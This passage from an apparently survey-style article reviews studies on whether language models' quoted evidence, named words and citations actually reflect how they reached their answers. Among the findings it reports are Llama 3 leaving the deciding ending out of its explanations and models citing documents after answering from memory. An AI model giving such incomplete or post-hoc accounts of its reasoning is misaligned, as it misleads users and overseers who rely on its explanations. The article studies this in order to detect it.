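Elbakian and Carton conclude that it does not matter whether a model quotes evidence before or after answering. That is true of Gemini, but GPT-4 was about 4 to 5 points more accurate on four datasets when it answered first. They also report that asking for evidence improved accuracy on Evidence Inference and HealthFC, but the accuracy figures for quoting first exclude texts for which the model returned no valid quotation. GPT-4's gain on Evidence Inference therefore compares its accuracy on about 180 reports with its accuracy on the full sample, and the missing reports may have been the hardest.

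Surprisingly, on four of the five datasets, GPT-4 was more accurate when given only the evidence people had marked than when it was given the full document and produced only an answer. But the marked evidence can reveal the label, as it can in e-SNLI. In SciFact, for example, an empty selection suggests that the abstract contains no relevant information.

Elbakian and Carton accept that quotations produced by prompting need not be faithful to the model. They ask instead whether users can take wrong evidence as a sign of a wrong answer. On SciFact, the F1 overlap between GPT-4's quotations and the marked evidence was 0.76 when its answer was correct and 0.11 when it was wrong, and on WikiAttack it was 0.85 and 0.15. On HealthFC, the overlap was 0.37 and 0.29, so the quality of the evidence was a weak sign of whether the answer was correct.

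The scoring may partly explain the large differences. If an abstract contains no relevant information, people have marked nothing in it, so a model that wrongly answers "support" and quotes a sentence gets zero precision. This would fit GPT-4's wrong answers on SciFact, where recall was 0.75 but precision was only 0.12. A user without the human marks would still have to recognize that the quotation was irrelevant.

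### Asking for a rationale or measuring one

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the words a model names as important affect its answer. The researchers asked each model to name the words behind its predicted label, masked those words and counted how often the label changed. They compared this with masking words chosen by gradient or attention scores.

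The test didn't work on some models without further training. Mistral 7B almost never changed its label on e-SNLI, even when the researchers masked every word of the input. Several models gave the same label to most examples, so masking could not show which words mattered. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore trained the open models on each classification task and repeated the test. The table shows the percentage of e-SNLI labels that masking changed after this training.

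| Model | Words the model named | Words with the highest gradients | Random words | Words people marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.3 | 50.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.0 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.3 | 45.0 | 28.3 | 51.0 |

For two of the three models, masking the words they named had less effect than masking random words. On FEVER and a set of short medical biographies, the named words did better than random ones but worse than the best gradient method.

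The comparison puts prompting at some disadvantage. The models sometimes listed too few words or words that were not in the text, so the program masked less. Training on classification may also have made them worse at listing important words. For Llama 3, the overlap between listed words and human marks on e-SNLI fell from 43.1 to 30.0 after training. But users who prompt a model face these problems too, and the result is a good reason not to treat a model's own list of important words as a measurement.

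### When the predictor already knows the answer

Even a hard cut does not ensure that the answer is based on the evidence, because a language model can answer from facts it learned in training. Suppose the question is which city is Australia's capital, and the selector passes on the sentence "Parliament House opened in 1988". The predictor will probably answer "Canberra", although the sentence does not name the city. The narrow guarantee holds because the unselected text did not influence the answer, but the selected sentence may not have influenced it either.

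This also complicates the usual test of sufficiency. If the model answers correctly when given only the question and the selected evidence, the evidence may be sufficient, or the model may have needed only the question. Selection-Inference reduces the problem by withholding the question from the predictor. That works for puzzles in which two facts combine into a third, but a system that answers questions about ordinary documents usually has to tell the predictor what to look for.

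Creswell and Shanahan checked whether their system needed the facts it received. For science questions, they replaced the facts with those from another problem. For logic puzzles, they removed the facts and left only the rules. They ran their system without search and compared it with models that write a proof and an answer in one pass, including EntailmentWriter, an earlier proof-writing model that they extended to answer questions. The figures are accuracy in percent.

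| Method | Science: correct facts | Science: unrelated facts | Puzzles: complete | Puzzles: facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and inference | 72.4 | 9.4 | 78.3 | 29.5 |
| Proof and answer | 64.6 | 30.0 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| EntailmentWriter with answer | 50.0 | 23.0 | 53.5 | 53.4 |

The science result is weaker evidence than it seems. With four options, as in the airport question, guessing gives 25%, close to what the one-pass models scored when given unrelated facts. Selection and inference scored lower partly because it could answer "Unknown". The puzzle result is more convincing. Removing the facts lowered the one-pass models' accuracy by about 4 points or less, so they had hardly used the facts. The puzzles concern made-up people and animals, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. Creswell and Shanahan suggest that the models looked for rules that resembled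 the question.

Knowledge from training may also explain some of Elbakian and Carton's results. GPT-4 still answered 72.1% of Evidence Inference questions correctly after they removed the marked evidence. They attribute many of these correct answers to other useful evidence in the document. That is plausible for long trial reports, but the model could also have guessed correctly or learned the result in training, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

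### When the selector decides first

The selector also has access to the model's knowledge and reads both the question and the full text, so it can determine the answer through its choice of evidence. Suppose the list in the earlier puzzle includes both a white lion and a green lion. If the selector picks the white one, the predictor will infer that Greg is white. The reader can see which lion the answer relied on, as Creswell and colleagues point out, but not why the selector preferred it. In the later system, the model that scores chains of reasoning also reads the question and all the facts, so it has a similar influence.

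Puli and colleagues found a clear case of missing evidence in Llama 3's explanations. They generated 10,000 film reviews from a template. Each review describes the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another, then ends with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. The ending is a control-flow feature because it determines which adjective applies to the film.

Llama 3 was asked for the sentiment of each review and the words that explained it. One review called the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow". Llama 3 gave only "hollow" as its explanation when the review had its ordinary ending, and only "resplendent" when the ending was reversed. It must have used the ending to choose between the adjectives, but it left the ending out of its explanation. The same thing happened in more than 70% of the reviews. The STRIPE-X score on the five most common selections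 was −2.78, far below the −0.69 threshold for encoding.

The prompt may have encouraged the omission, because it instructed Llama 3 to include all the words it had looked at but also to select as few words as possible. The reviews are also artificial, so the 70% is not an estimate for ordinary text. The test still shows that instructing a model to give complete evidence does not guarantee that it will.

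Llama 3 gave its answer before its explanation, but a hard cut would not have revealed the problem. A second call that received only "hollow" would probably correctly answer "negative", even though the evidence left out the ending.

### Pipelines that gather evidence before answering

Systems that search for documents before answering often separate the search from the answer. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model splits a claim into smaller claims, searches the web and summarizes the evidence. The model then gives a verdict from the claims and the summary, without the original search results.

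The predictor sees only the summary, but the summary is new text rather than a selection from the sources. It can omit or distort what the sources say. It can also state a verdict outright, since the model that writes it has read the claim. Requiring exact quotations would prevent the model from writing its own verdict, so it could convey one only through its choice of sentences.

A hard cut can also remove information that the predictor needs. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports that pipelines of language models lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy where one stage passes its output to the next. In its experiments, only the first stage reads the original problem. In one version, that stage passes on the quantities and the question. In another, it also passes on every stated relationship between the quantities. An invented example is "Ann has 12 apples, three times as many as Ben.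 How many does Ben have?", where a list containing only 12, 3 and the question does not show whether to multiply or divide.

The study also tests giving later stages the original problem again. In a pipeline meant to explain its answers, the predictor would then no longer be limited to the selected evidence, because it could use anything in the problem. A developer therefore has to pass on more evidence, accept some errors or give up the guarantee of faithfulness.

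Output can look right even when evidence is missing. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) deliberately damaged the evidence passed between the stages of a pipeline. The stages became less successful at tasks that depended on the evidence, but their outputs followed the required format slightly better, if anything, so checking the format would not have revealed the problem.

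### Swapping and removing the evidence

A citation can support an answer without having influenced it, because a model may answer from memory and then find a document that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization and reports experimental evidence that it happens. The paper defines a faithful citation as one that the model relied on to produce the statement. If a citation is faithful, changing the relevant information in the cited document should lead the model to change its statement or arrive at it in another way. An unchanged answer is therefore hard to interpret, since it could come from another document that contains the same information.

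*ProvenAI* (2026) separately measures whether the answer is correct, whether the model cites the expected documents, and whether removing a document changes the answer or the citations. A model can do well on the first two measures even if the cited document had no effect on the answer.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) applies a swap test to legal reasoning by replacing the legal authority a model has to apply and checking whether the verdict changes. Almost every response names the authority because the models repeat it in their opening sentence, so a mention doesn't show that the authority affected the verdict. The swap test is also imperfect evidence, because a model that answers "no" under both authorities may be right both times, and a model may change its verdict in response to any change in the prompt, even a legally irrelevant one.

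One way to allow for this instability is to compare the cited passages with random ones. *SAE-Audit* (2026) made this comparison for 250 clinical trial protocols. Two language models predicted outcomes such as whether a trial would be completed, and each quoted up to five passages as evidence. The researchers deleted the quoted passages, or kept only those passages, and measured how much the prediction changed. They then repeated this with the same number of random passages of the same length. If deleting the quotations changes the prediction no more than deleting random text, the quotations explain little about the prediction.

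The study also tested a simpler predictor that adds up weighted scores for concepts found in a language model's internal activity. Its explanation lists the five concepts that contributed most. For trial completion, this explanation was more faithful than either language model's quotations. This is not very surprising, because the contributions are part of the calculation that produces the prediction, while a language model writes its quotations as additional text.

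### From selected words to concepts

*Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLARITY, which adds concepts to a select-then-predict model. A selector keeps a stretch of text, a second component converts it into scores between 0 and 1 for a set of concepts, and a predictor uses the scores to choose a label. This design is meant to show which words the model used and which concepts it linked them to. A user can also change a concept's score to see how the prediction changes.

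CLARITY was almost as accurate as a standard BERT classifier. Using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, it reached 90.6% on AGNews and 90.1% on SST, compared with 91.0% and 90.7% for the standard classifier. In a test with BERT, the prediction from the selected words alone matched the prediction from the full text 92% of the time.

In CLARITY, information about dropped words can still reach the predictor, because the concept scores come from vectors that a language model computed from the whole text. An optional connection also lets the predictor use the language model's output directly, bypassing the concepts.

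The concepts were hard to interpret. The ten most active concepts were active in all 20 examples analysed. One of them scored between 0.87 and 0.88 for food, service, ambience and noise in restaurant reviews, so it did not distinguish between these subjects. Changing one concept at a time barely changed the prediction in four of five examples. Bailleux and colleagues suggest that the concepts worked as a group instead of representing separate ideas.
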